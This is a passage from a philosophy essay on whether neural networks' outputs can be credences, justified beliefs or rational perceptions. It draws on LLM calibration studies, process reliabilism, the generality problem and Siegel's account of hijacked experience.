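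The proof does not establish whether training finds such improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it does when the improvements are easy to learn. For that, the model must be able to predict its likely answer before it starts writing, which seems plausible when the question is the capital of France but not when it requires a long calculation. As they expected, base models became badly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The models were often underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up a fairly small share of the 50 answers. Models that could easily learn to predict the distribution of their own answers also tended to be better calibrated.

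Later training often broke this kind of calibration too. In one family of models built from the same base, the version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences did not.

### Do the probabilities obey the axioms?

Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A model might be well calibrated on "Is it X?" questions and on "Is it not X?" questions, and still assign 0.7 to both X and not-X in a particular case. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for this in 160 cases, each with three possible labels (for example, one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither). They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

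The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of "yes" as its first token. Under the first-token measure, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

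We can use Joyce's argument to calculate how much these misses reduce accuracy. If the two probabilities add up to $1+e$, subtracting $e/2$ from each lowers their total Brier score by exactly $e^2/2$, whether the statement is true or false. A miss of 0.293 therefore adds about 0.043 to the score, and a miss of 0.064 adds only 0.002. By this measure, Jev's incoherence does little harm to its accuracy. It could matter more to a program that acts whenever a probability passes some threshold.

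Matta and colleagues tested a different axiom, that a coherent model should not become less confident when it is given the answer to the first step of a two-step question. For example, "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" becomes easier once the director's name is supplied. They estimated confidence from the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, and a reasoning model from the Qwen family was less confident about the easier question in 31% of cases. When the model rated its own answers in words, violations fell to 4.9%, but mainly because it was almost certain of everything. Its stated probabilities for rival answers to the same question should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

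Matta and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for these failures. The model's credences may be incoherent, or the spread of its sampled answers may not match its credences. The answers vary because a computer picks tokens at random, and this variation may have nothing to do with uncertainty about where a film director was born.

Coherence also applies over time. If a model answers the same question repeatedly, its earlier answers give it no new evidence about the world, so the average of its later probabilities should equal its present one. A stable average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model's probabilities on common-sense questions drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When they put a few separately sampled answers in the prompt, most of the drift disappeared.

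More capable models may do considerably better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 gave a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1.

### A credence or a forecast of text

Even a coherent and calibrated probability might not be the network's own credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean this literally. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

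One of their concerns is a setting called temperature, which users can change. A model computes a number $x_k$ for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities by the formula

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 when $T$ is 1. If the user halves the temperature, "yes" rises to 0.94, and if the user doubles it, "yes" falls to 0.67. The weights are the same throughout, so these can't all be the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the natural choice, because models normally train at that setting. But what the model learned at that setting was to predict tokens, so this removes the distortion without showing that the probability is about anything except text.

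Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish several things that an output probability might estimate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin should assign "heads" the probability it has in such stories, which might be 75%. A model used to predict the next toss should always output "heads", since that is right most often. Only a model that estimates the coin's behaviour should give 60%. An output that is perfect for one of these purposes can therefore be wrong for the others. They recommend prompting the model to include a probability in its answer, so that the number is explicitly about the coin.

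This seems right about what the number means, but a stated probability is also text the model generates. As Keeling and Street note, a model could state well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person, without having any credences of its own. Evidence that the same degree of confidence also guides the model's other answers would help distinguish credences from imitation.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for 16 answers. Some were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. They then tried to predict some of the answers from a single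 number inferred from the model's other answers to the same case.

For the most capable models, predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and allowing a second number for each case made no detectable difference. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and they often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently.

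This is the best evidence so far that a stated probability can express something that works like a credence. It is compatible with the failures of coherence, partly because most of those failures came from weaker models and partly because this test is more lenient. The test only requires the inferred number to rise and fall with the model's answers, so a model that consistently gave too much probability to both a statement and its negation could pass.

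Such a credence also may not belong to the weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded the answer. Each model's weights were the same every time, so the credence, if there is one, belongs at least partly to a particular run of the model.

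Although the driving network's output unit is about pedestrians and not words, the network also learned to predict something people produced, namely the labels on its training images. Suppose that in one kind of street scene, a pedestrian is partly hidden behind a van in eight images out of ten, and the people who labelled the images noticed only half of these pedestrians. Training on log loss will push the network's output for such scenes towards 0.4. The output will then be well calibrated to the labels, but the braking system will use 0.4 as the probability that a pedestrian is there, when that probability is 0.8.

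## Justification as the reliability of the process behind a state

A report can be true even though something went wrong in producing it. In the driving case, the network's output rose to 0.8 because of a human figure painted on a road sign, and a pedestrian happened to be standing out of sight behind a van. The cause of the report doesn't affect whether it is true, but it does affect whether it is justified, at least according to reliabilism. On this leading theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

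### When a process justifies a belief

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the theory its best-known form, process reliabilism. We regard beliefs as justified when they come from normal vision, memory or good reasoning, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation. Goldman proposes that reliability explains this difference, since the first group of processes mostly leads to true beliefs and the second often leads to false ones.

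In its simplest version, the principle is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process. But even excellent reasoning gives false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman divides the principle in two:

- If none of the inputs to the process are beliefs, as in vision, the resulting belief is justified if the process is reliable.
- If some of the inputs are beliefs, as in reasoning and memory, the resulting belief is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that its results are mostly true when its inputs are true.

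For Goldman, only the reliability of the process that produced a belief makes it justified, so the belief's whole history matters. Someone who reasons perfectly from premises picked up by wishful thinking doesn't reach a justified conclusion. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman sets no exact threshold for how reliable the process must be. The believer doesn't have to know anything about the process. If you learned a fact from a good source and have forgotten the source, your belief can still be justified.

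To deal with evidence that people ignore, Goldman adds the condition that a believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Suppose Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia as a child and that his memories of being seven are false. They made this up, and his memories are genuine, but he isn't justified if he keeps trusting those memories, because he could have thought about what his parents told him and given up his beliefs as a result.

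Goldman admits in a note that his principles can count a belief as justified even when the long chain of reasoning behind it is unreliable overall. Suppose a language model does a calculation in 20 steps, and each step is right 97% of the time if the earlier ones are. Every step is conditionally reliable, but unless some errors cancel out, the final answer is right only about 54% of the time, since $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. Goldman replies that the principles describe our ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. That is a fair defence of an account of ordinary usage, but anyone who relies on the model should measure the reliability of the whole chain.

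### Three candidates for the process

To apply the principles to the driving network, we will count any output above 0.5 as a report that a pedestrian is ahead, leaving aside for now whether such a report is a belief. We will call a process reliable if it is right at least 90% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented. We still have to decide which process produced the report.

The process could be the training run. Suppose the engineers trained the network 20 times from different random starting weights, and only 6 runs produced a network that met their standard. Training then succeeds 30% of the time, so the report is unjustified.

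The process could instead be the trained network. The engineers tested all 20 networks and put one of the good ones in the car. That network's reports are right 95% of the time, so the report is justified.

The process could instead be the particular pathway in the network that responded to the painted figure and raised the output on this frame. Suppose 40 of the network's reports depended on a painted or printed figure, and a real pedestrian happened to be there in 10 of these cases. The pathway is right 25% of the time, so the report is unjustified.

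Goldman counts only events inside the organism as part of a cognitive process, because justification concerns how well someone deals with the information that reaches them. This seems to exclude training, since a computer running a learning algorithm adjusts the network from outside. But his theory is also supposed to take account of a belief's whole history, and training is part of the history of every output. These two requirements rarely conflict for people, because their learning happens inside them, but they do conflict for networks, and the theory doesn't settle which should take priority.

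The 30% figure for training also seems less damaging given that the engineers tested the networks before choosing one. If the process is "train 20 networks and keep one that passes the tests", it could be very reliable.

### The generality problem

Goldman recognised that the reliability of a process depends on how broadly we describe it. A single event has no success rate, so we have to assign it to a type, and every event belongs to many types. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of Smith, who looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced this belief is an instance of perception, of vision, of vision in good light and of vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and these types may differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

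The table shows how the verdict on the car's report changes with the range of reports we count, again with invented numbers.

| Reports counted | Number | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| At night | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| At night in this street | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| At night in this street with the sign in view | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| This report only | 1 | 1 | 100% |

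With a threshold of 90%, the report is justified, unjustified, justified, unjustified and justified, reading down the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a process's record across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the case in question. The top row uses the most global measure, but reliability can be local in several ways.

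Machine learning researchers normally state which test set they used. This makes the reliability figure definite, but it does not explain why those images are the relevant ones for judging a particular report. In this example, 8,800 of the 9,000 daytime reports were correct, or about 98%. If half of the reports in the test set had come at night, the network would have scored 84% instead of 95%. The report about the pedestrian would then have changed from justified to unjustified, although the car, the street and the network would have been the same. Using one figure for the whole test set also gives every report the same grade, including the ones that depended on a road sign.

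The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks there are no objective grounds for choosing the area in which to measure a process's reliability. He imagines someone looking at the only real barn in a county that also contains 999 barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. This person's way of recognising barns is very unreliable within the county but reliable within the state, because the other 99 counties have only real barns. It is unreliable within the country, because façades are common in the other states, and reliable within the world as a whole, where barns outnumber façades.

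Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies on behalf of a related theory, on which knowledge requires a low risk of believing something when it is false. Each façade should count according to how likely the person is to end up in front of it, so we don't have to choose an area and count everything inside it equally. Suppose façades always fool this person and empty fields never do. If there is a 2% chance that a place without a barn, among those the person might be in, has a façade, the chance of avoiding the false belief at such a place is

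$$0 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.98 = 0.98$$

A thousand more façades on a distant coast would hardly change this.

For a car, the corresponding advice is to weight each kind of scene by how likely the car is to meet it. This is much better than using whatever images were easy to collect, but it doesn't remove the choice completely, because the chance of meeting the road sign was small when the car set off and close to 1 once it had turned into the street.

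Others have looked to psychology for the right description of the process. Beddor reports an experiment by Martin Jönsson, who showed people 16 clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the clips, more than half of the people chose the same verb. Perhaps the relevant type of process is the one people ordinarily name with such verbs, but people have no comparable habits for describing what happens in a network's middle layers.

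Jack Lyons's proposal suits networks better. On his view, the relevant type is the algorithm that produced the belief, together with the variables that systematically affect how it runs, such as lighting and the size of the image on the retina. Applied to the table, this would exclude the street name, which the network has no access to, but keep the darkness and the sign. But a network applies the same algorithm to every image, and every pixel affects how it runs. If we included every pixel, the type would contain just one image and we would be back at the bottom row. We therefore have to group the images, and we can learn from experiments which differences the network responds to, but not how finely to divide the images.

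### Reliability without belief or truth

Churchland admires Goldman's idea of explaining knowledge by the reliability of the mechanisms that produce it, but thinks the overwhelming majority of human knowledge has nothing to do with attitudes to propositions. A dog, for example, can know how to swim without believing anything about the physics of water. Churchland therefore keeps reliability but replaces truth with representational success, the match between distances in a network's map and similarities in the world. Roughly, knowledge then requires the map to come from a mechanism that generally produces successful activation patterns.

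It is hard to see how to calculate reliability for a neural network's representations. A process that produces 80 true beliefs out of 100 is 80% reliable, but representational success belongs to a whole set of activation patterns, so no single pattern can succeed or fail in this sense. We could count whole maps instead. If 80 out of 100 training runs gave a hidden layer whose distances matched the world, training would be 80% reliable. But that figure would describe the training method, and we still wouldn't know how often the trained network puts a new face in the right place.

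Guarini and colleagues raise a different objection, which builds on their point that we can judge how well a network sorts faces without knowing its map. If a network sorted faces badly, we would call it unreliable before anyone had examined its hidden layer. Churchland's definition would not justify this, because it makes reliability depend on facts about the map that nobody has checked.

Reliabilists can't make this complaint about unconsulted facts in general, because on Goldman's theory too, whether a belief is justified depends on facts that the believer may never learn. The problem is that facts about the map seem to be the wrong ones. If sorting well guaranteed a good map, we would learn nothing more about reliability by inspecting the map. And we would still call a network reliable if it could sort every face correctly with a poor map. Churchland also can't define a good map as one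 that leads to successful behaviour, since he rejects the corresponding theory of truth.

A simpler way to do without belief is to count a distance reading as a success if it is within a metre of the true distance. If 930 of 1,000 readings succeed, the layers that produce them are 93% reliable, whether or not the network believes anything. This method requires us to choose a tolerance, and it still relies on truth in a small way, because it is either true or false that the obstacle is within a metre of the reading.

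### Right answers from the wrong cue

Suppose a classifier learns to tell sheep from goats using 500 photographs of sheep and 500 of goats. In the photographs, 475 of the sheep are standing on grass and 475 of the goats are on rock. A classifier that responded only to the ground would get 950 photographs right, or 95%. At a farm where 80% of the sheep are on rock and 80% of the goats are on grass, it would be right 20% of the time.

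When this classifier correctly labels a sheep on grass, any luck involved is different from Smith's in Gettier's example. Smith had good evidence about who would get the job, but the belief he drew from it was true by coincidence. The classifier's success is no coincidence, because most sheep in the photographs it learned from are on grass. Its weakness is that it would still answer "sheep" if we replaced the sheep with a goat and left the grass alone.

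The barn case is closer to the classifier's. The person looking at the real barn has normal eyesight and a true belief, but could easily have been looking at a façade. Both the person and the classifier are right only because of their surroundings. But the person responds to how barns look and can be fooled only by things that look like barns, while the classifier doesn't respond to the animal at all.

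A reliabilist can easily explain what is wrong with the classifier if the range of cases includes the second farm. Explaining it is harder if sheep happen never to stand on rock, because the classifier would then have a perfect record, yet most of us would still think that it couldn't recognise sheep. Goldman leaves open whether reliability depends only on what actually happens in the long run or also on what would happen in other realistic situations. For shortcuts like this one, the second reading seems clearly better, since a sheep could wander onto a rock. An engineer can test for this kind of reliability by pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds.

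Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, use the barn case to argue that accuracy can't be the whole of justification. They consider systems that learn to predict signals from their own sensors. Each prediction estimates a sum of future values in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $C$ is the signal and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. A system that guesses at random will occasionally have no error at a given moment, so we need to check more than one moment, but it isn't clear how many. We can't check every possible state of the world, and, like Brandom, they see nothing in the world that favours one selection of states over another.

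They then compared two predictions of the angle of a robot arm's elbow while a person controlled the arm. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the predictions looked about 2.5 seconds ahead. The two systems had the same task and learning rule, and differed only in how they represented their inputs. One system's prediction began to rise before the angle rose and to fall before it fell. The other's just followed the angle, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If we judged by accuracy alone, the system that wasn't really predicting would have the better claim to knowledge.

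The example is a good warning about relying on average error, but it is more like the classifier that responds to grass than the barn case. The follower was accurate throughout for a shallow reason, rather than on one occasion because its surroundings happened to be favourable. A reliabilist could also say that Kearney and Pilarski counted the wrong successes. If we want warning of when the arm will change direction, we should count how often a system predicts these changes, and by this measure the follower is completely unreliable.

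### Recall inside a language model

Researchers can sometimes find out which process led to a language model's answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" to two fairly small models, one Llama and one Mistral. They wanted to know whether activations differ between true and false answers, or between answers a model recalls and those it makes up.

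To separate these possibilities, they divided the false answers into two kinds. They blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the later words of the prompt and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next word. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. For example, a model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because its training text strongly links Obama with Chicago. The same link would give a correct answer about where Obama taught law. If the change was smaller, they called the error unassociated. These errors occur when a model has learned almost nothing about an obscure person and names a city anyway.

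The Llama model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A probe on the activations at the last word of the prompt distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability that the model gave to its answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and was no better than chance for associated ones, at 0.49. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts of that kind. With the same training on associated errors, it declined only 33%.

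They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name at least as much as correct answers typically do. But the two groups also looked alike in tests where the definition didn't guarantee it, such as corrupting the activations at the name itself. The study covers only short factual completions. An AUROC of 0.69 is also still better than chance, so a little information about truth may remain.

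The more successful truth probes were mostly tested on statements about well-known facts, while this study looked at the model's own mistakes, so its finding doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs. If a model has something like a belief that Obama was born in Chicago, we would expect it to mark that answer as true, just as a person with that belief would. The study is therefore better evidence that such a mark can't be used to detect the model's errors than that the mark doesn't exist.

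For a reliabilist, the two answers "Chicago" come from the same process and should get the same grade, although one is false. Reliabilism allows this because it accepts that a justified belief can be false. If all the correct answers came from recall, recall was right in 3,506 of 4,912 cases, which gives an estimated grade of 71%. The real figure is probably lower, because Cheang and colleagues put all the correct answers in one group, including any that depended only weakly on the name. Among the subjects with the most visitors to their Wikipedia pages, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were associated errors, and the same calculation gives 79%. The generality problem therefore arises here too, since the grade depends on how broadly we define the process.

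A probe of this kind could therefore be useful even if it can't detect truth. It might show that an answer came from recall rather than a guess, which would help us judge how far to trust answers of that sort. We would still have to check a particular recalled answer against something outside the model to find out whether it is true.

### Accurate beliefs and reasonable ones

A language model can give a wrong answer because its training text was wrong. If engineers train a model on text that consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then gives Berlin as the location, its answer is a reasonable conclusion from bad evidence.

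Herrmann and Levinstein considered making reasonableness one of their standards for belief instead of accuracy. They grant that this might be more appealing philosophically, because developers control a model's training text and prompts and could deceive it about almost anything, like the demon Descartes imagined. But accuracy explains a model's success better. It is also easier to test, because it is very hard to work out which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

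In a footnote, they allow an exception for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data, which might form beliefs that aren't accurate at all. In that case, they think a test of reasonableness might be more worthwhile. The model that puts the tower in Berlin is a clear example, though the exception isn't limited to deliberate falsehoods.

This model also raises a difficulty for reliabilism, the new evil demon problem. Beddor describes Renée, whose life seems ordinary but whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Her perception is unreliable, yet many people think she is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her. One reply is to judge a process by how it performs in its normal conditions, meaning those in which it can do its job. Perception would then justify Renée's belief, because it gives true beliefs in normal conditions.

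The reply works quite well if the model's job is to learn facts from ordinary text, because its method of learning would have given the right city if the text had been ordinary. But a network gets its job from its designers, as a car's fuel gauge does. If the engineers built the model to answer questions about a fictional Europe, false text was normal for it, and it did its job. Its answer would then be right about the fiction, and grading it as a belief about the real tower would be a mistake.

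### Brandom's parrot and the demand for reasons

Brandom has a more basic objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the range of cases. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person, but it makes no claim, because it can't treat "that's red" as a reason for anything else or give a reason for it. According to Zalabardo, Brandom thinks that when we call something knowledge, we treat it as a claim that can be a premise or a conclusion in reasoning, treat the person as entitled to it, and accept it ourselves. The reliability of a process can provide the entitlement, but it can't make the parrot's squawk a claim.

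The driving network seems to be in the same position as the parrot. Its output affects the brakes, but nothing in the network counts for or against "a pedestrian is ahead" as a reason would. A language model is a harder case, because it can go from "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "so it isn't in Germany". Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that such models still have only reliabilist justification. On this view, a model reliably passes on information whose grounds people have already established, but only someone who understands those grounds has knowledge.

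A reliabilist can answer that the parrot isn't a counterexample. Goldman's principles give the conditions under which a belief is justified, so they don't apply to a bird that has no beliefs. Brandom may be right about what it takes to have a belief, and reliability may still be enough to justify one. This seems a good reply, but it also means that reliabilism can't show that a network's states are justified unless we have some other reason to count them as beliefs.

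Goldman thinks the demand for reasons also excludes too much, because young children and animals have justified beliefs without any beliefs about where these came from. Brandom argues that knowledge without reasons could only be the exception, and Zalabardo replies that Brandom hasn't made a convincing case for this.

An example from Keith Lehrer gives Brandom's side some support. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in the brain of a man called Truetemp, who then finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. The process is extremely reliable, but most people don't think the belief is justified. Beddor suggests that it is unjustified because Truetemp knows that people can't normally tell the temperature so precisely, and he ought to take this into account. A baby with a similar power would have no such evidence, and Beddor is inclined to think that its beliefs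 would be justified.

If that is right, the driving network is more like the baby, because it has no information about what cameras and networks can detect. A language model is more like Truetemp, because it was trained on a lot of text about the mistakes language models make. It may also be able to check its answers. If it would withdraw an answer when asked to check it, then by the condition Goldman added for Jones, the answer probably wasn't justified in the first place.

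### Weights, activations and outputs

The process behind the weights is training, along with any later changes that engineers make. We can sensibly ask how often a training method produces networks that meet some standard, but whether the method can justify what the weights hold depends on whether training counts as the network's own learning. Suppose engineers edit a model's weights so that it gives a true answer it didn't give before. This resembles Goldman's example of a surgeon who operates on someone's brain and suddenly makes them believe, correctly, that they are in a certain brain state. He thinks this belief is unjustified, even if having it guarantees that it is true. The model's new answer is also unjustified if editing is like surgery, but it could be justified if editing is more like teaching and the engineers check their facts.

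Activations have a clearer history, because the earlier layers produce them from each image. We can measure how often those layers encode a distance correctly to within a metre, and how often the later layers produce correct braking when the encoded distance is right. The second measure is a kind of conditional reliability, and together the two can show which part of the network caused a mistake. But Goldman's principles don't make an encoded distance justified or unjustified unless it is a belief.

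Process reliabilism fits outputs best, because people have agreed on what outputs mean and can check whether they are right. An engineer who wants to know whether to trust the report about the pedestrian should look at reports that arose in a similar way, but needs enough of them. The 20 reports with the sign in view are more relevant than the full 10,000, but they are so few that, with 11 correct, a 95% confidence interval for their reliability runs from about 34% to 74%. The engineer could narrow the interval by driving past more signs of this kind at night.

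## Justification as responsiveness to reasons in perception

The engineer who drives past more road signs at night is measuring a success rate, but many philosophers think justification depends at least partly on whether a state rests on good reasons. If you believe it will rain because you have seen black clouds, the clouds are your reason, and we can ask how good it is. Perception is a hard case for this idea because seeing something seems to give you reasons for beliefs without needing a reason itself.

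On the traditional view, experiences are "unjustified justifiers", meaning that they can justify beliefs but are themselves neither justified nor unjustified, much as a headache is neither. For example, the experience of seeing a red door can justify the belief that the door is red. Siegel's *Epistemic Charge* quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's explanation of why experiences can't be justified or unjustified, "Being so passive, they have no such standing", though Sosa ultimately rejected this view.

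The view also helps with the regress problem. If every justified belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of support never ends. Experiences could end the chain, because they would support beliefs without needing support themselves. Philosophers call this kind of theory foundationalism, and Ghijsen (2018), in *Predictive processing and foundationalism about perception*, counts its answer to the regress among its main attractions.

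### An embryo under the microscope

Siegel argues that experiences can be rational or irrational. In Siegel, in *The Rationality of Perception*, a set of replies to critics of her book of that name, the main example is a probably apocryphal story about early users of microscopes. Preformationists believed that embryos exist ready-made in sperm cells. Suppose that one of them holds this theory on poor grounds, looks at a sperm cell, and sees an embryo in it because of the theory. The argument then runs as follows:

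1. An unjustified belief can shape what someone sees.
2. An experience shaped in this way gives the belief less support than an ordinary experience would, because otherwise the belief could confirm itself.
3. The loss of support makes sense if the experience is a conclusion that the person has unconsciously inferred from the belief, and so inherits its faults.
4. Conclusions of inferences can be rational or irrational.

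So some experiences are rational or irrational.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. If the preformationist's experience gave him the usual amount of support, he could go from an unjustified theory to a well-justified one just by looking, since the best explanation of an embryo in the cell is that the theory is true. That looks like confirmation bias, but it is also odd to tell someone not to believe his eyes when he has no idea that anything is wrong. Siegel calls this the problem of hijacked experiences, and concludes that the experience gives the preformationist less support than usual.

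She uses the term "epistemic charge" for the property that experiences would have. The charge can be positive or negative, counting for or against the person's rationality. Earlier mental states can change it, and the experience can pass it on to beliefs. One experience can have different charges for different contents. For example, Vivek, a vain performer, sees approval on neutral faces in the audience because he expects it. His vanity affects the expressions he sees but not the hair colours, so only the part of his experience about expressions has a negative charge.

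Siegel suggests that experiences have a charge because they present the world as being a certain way and so form part of a person's outlook. On her view, ordinary experiences start with a positive charge, which inference can raise or lower. If she is right, the notion of charge is hard to apply to a neural network, because her suggestion relies on what experiences are like for the person who has them.

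### Whether the fault is in the seeing

Sosa's remark suggests the objection that we don't do anything to bring about our experiences. Siegel replies that this is true of many beliefs too. We find ourselves believing that the neighbours are kind or that it is time for lunch. A toddler who has struggled into her socks believes they are on without deliberating, and we can still call her belief reasonable.

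Experiences are also hard to change, but so are some irrational beliefs. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after you have measured them, and nobody can talk a person out of certain delusions, which are some of our clearest examples of irrational belief. We can also stop relying on an experience that persists. Siegel thinks that someone who does this with the Müller-Lyer lines has nothing left to correct, whereas Vivek would still be somewhat irrational if his vanity kept making faces look approving to him after he had found out about it. These replies seem good, though they only remove reasons for denying that experiences can be irrational.

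A bigger problem is that the evidence doesn't settle whether beliefs affect experience. Stokes's *The Rationality of Perception*, a review of Siegel's book, describes a nervous speaker who thinks the audience looks bored. Anxiety may have changed how the faces looked, or the speaker may have seen them normally and misjudged them. Experiments on colour are ambiguous in the same way. What people know about the usual colours of things affects their answers about the colours they see, but researchers disagree about whether it affects the experience or only the judgement. Siegel assumes that it can affect the experience in order to explore what would follow. Stokes objects that a theory about how perception could work can't establish what people should believe unless their perception does work that way.

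Siegel accepts that the psychology is unsettled and aims to show that her view is coherent and plausible. Stokes's objection therefore still stands for human perception. The corresponding question about a network is easier to investigate, because engineers can check whether a written instruction given with an image changes the activations that encode the image or only how later layers use them.

Siegel argues that there may be nothing wrong with the step from a hijacked experience to the belief that follows, which is where a critic who accepts that such experiences occur might put the fault. Vivek doesn't jump to a conclusion when he believes that people are pleased. He believes what he sees, as everyone does, so the fault must arise before he forms the belief.

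The philosopher Adam Pautz gives a counterexample in which someone hallucinates a red sphere and then, without any noticeable break, really sees one. Pautz thinks the experience gives the same support throughout, even if something had hijacked the hallucination. Siegel replies that examples like this leave out social facts that matter when we judge how reasonable a person is. She considers cases in which a court acquitted someone, often a police officer, of shooting a Black man or boy, on the grounds that it was reasonable to believe he was dangerous. If protesters learned that a racist outlook had made the officer hallucinate a gun, she doesn't think they should withdraw their complaint.

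This is a strong reason to deny that the officer's belief was reasonable, but a weaker reason to call the experience itself irrational. A process reliabilist could criticise the belief on the grounds that the whole route from prejudice to experience to belief is unreliable. Siegel distinguishes the claim that hijacked experiences give less support for beliefs from the claim that they have an epistemic charge of their own, and the examples seem to support the first claim much better.

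### Perception as Bayesian inference

Psychologists have a different reason for calling perception inference. What reaches the eye rarely settles what is in front of it. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose a visual system treats bumps and dents as equally common, and assumes that light comes from above 90% of the time. The prior, the probability of a bump before the image arrives, is 0.5. The likelihood, the probability of this image given what is there, is 0.9 for a bump and 0.1 for a dent. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of a bump given the image:

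$$P(\text{bump} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

According to predictive processing theory, the brain approximates this calculation by predicting its own sensory signals. Higher levels of the visual system predict the activity of lower ones, and the difference between prediction and signal, the prediction error, travels back up and changes the estimate. Suppose you expect an obstacle 20 metres away but the signal indicates 12, an error of −8 metres. If the expectation and the signal are equally precise, the estimate moves halfway, to 16 metres. In fog, the signal might warrant only a quarter of the weight, and the estimate would move to 18. When the uncertainties are bell-shaped, as they are here, the result is exactly the mean of the posterior.

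Suppose the preformationist is 90% confident that the cell contains an embryo, and the blurred image fits both possibilities equally well. His confidence should stay at 90%. But if his visual system selects the more probable possibility, he will see an embryo. If he then treats this experience as new evidence that is ten times as likely if an embryo is there, the odds rise from 9:1 to 90:1, and his confidence rises to about 99%. He has counted his own theory twice, because the theory, not the image, led him to see an embryo.

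Siegel also raises this worry. Ghijsen points out that it arises only if people really strengthen their beliefs in this way, which predictive processing doesn't settle. The theory also doesn't imply that personal beliefs enter the calculation. Its priors may be assumptions inside the visual system, such as that light comes from above, which most people have never considered.

The philosopher Lu Teng raises a different problem in a comment on Siegel, in *Inference and Experience*. If a visual system selects the most probable hypothesis, that hypothesis could still have a posterior below 0.5. With three hypotheses at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the system would select the first, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. Teng worries that a great deal of perception would then count as jumping to conclusions. Siegel replies that we can have standards for inference without demanding ideal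 reasoning, and that the strength of a conclusion should depend on its support. On that standard, it seems fine to give the first hypothesis a credence of 0.4 but not to see the world as if it were true. The driving network partly avoids this fault because its output unit gives a probability.

### Whether perception can still be a foundation

If perception relies on what the brain has already learned, it seems to get support from that learning as well as give support to beliefs. Philosophers who accept predictive processing disagree about how this affects foundationalism.

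On one view, percepts can justify beliefs because inference has already justified the percepts. This justification is relative to the perceiver's priors. Someone who assumes that light comes from below will see a dent where others see a bump, and the percept is justified relative to that assumption. On this view, signals at the retina keep perception answerable to the world. They don't represent anything, so they can't be premises, but they can still be evidence, as telescope readings are evidence for an astronomer who knows how to interpret them. Priors change over time if they predict these signals badly. A prior gives a percept more than relative justification if different perceivers in the same environment would eventually settle on it.

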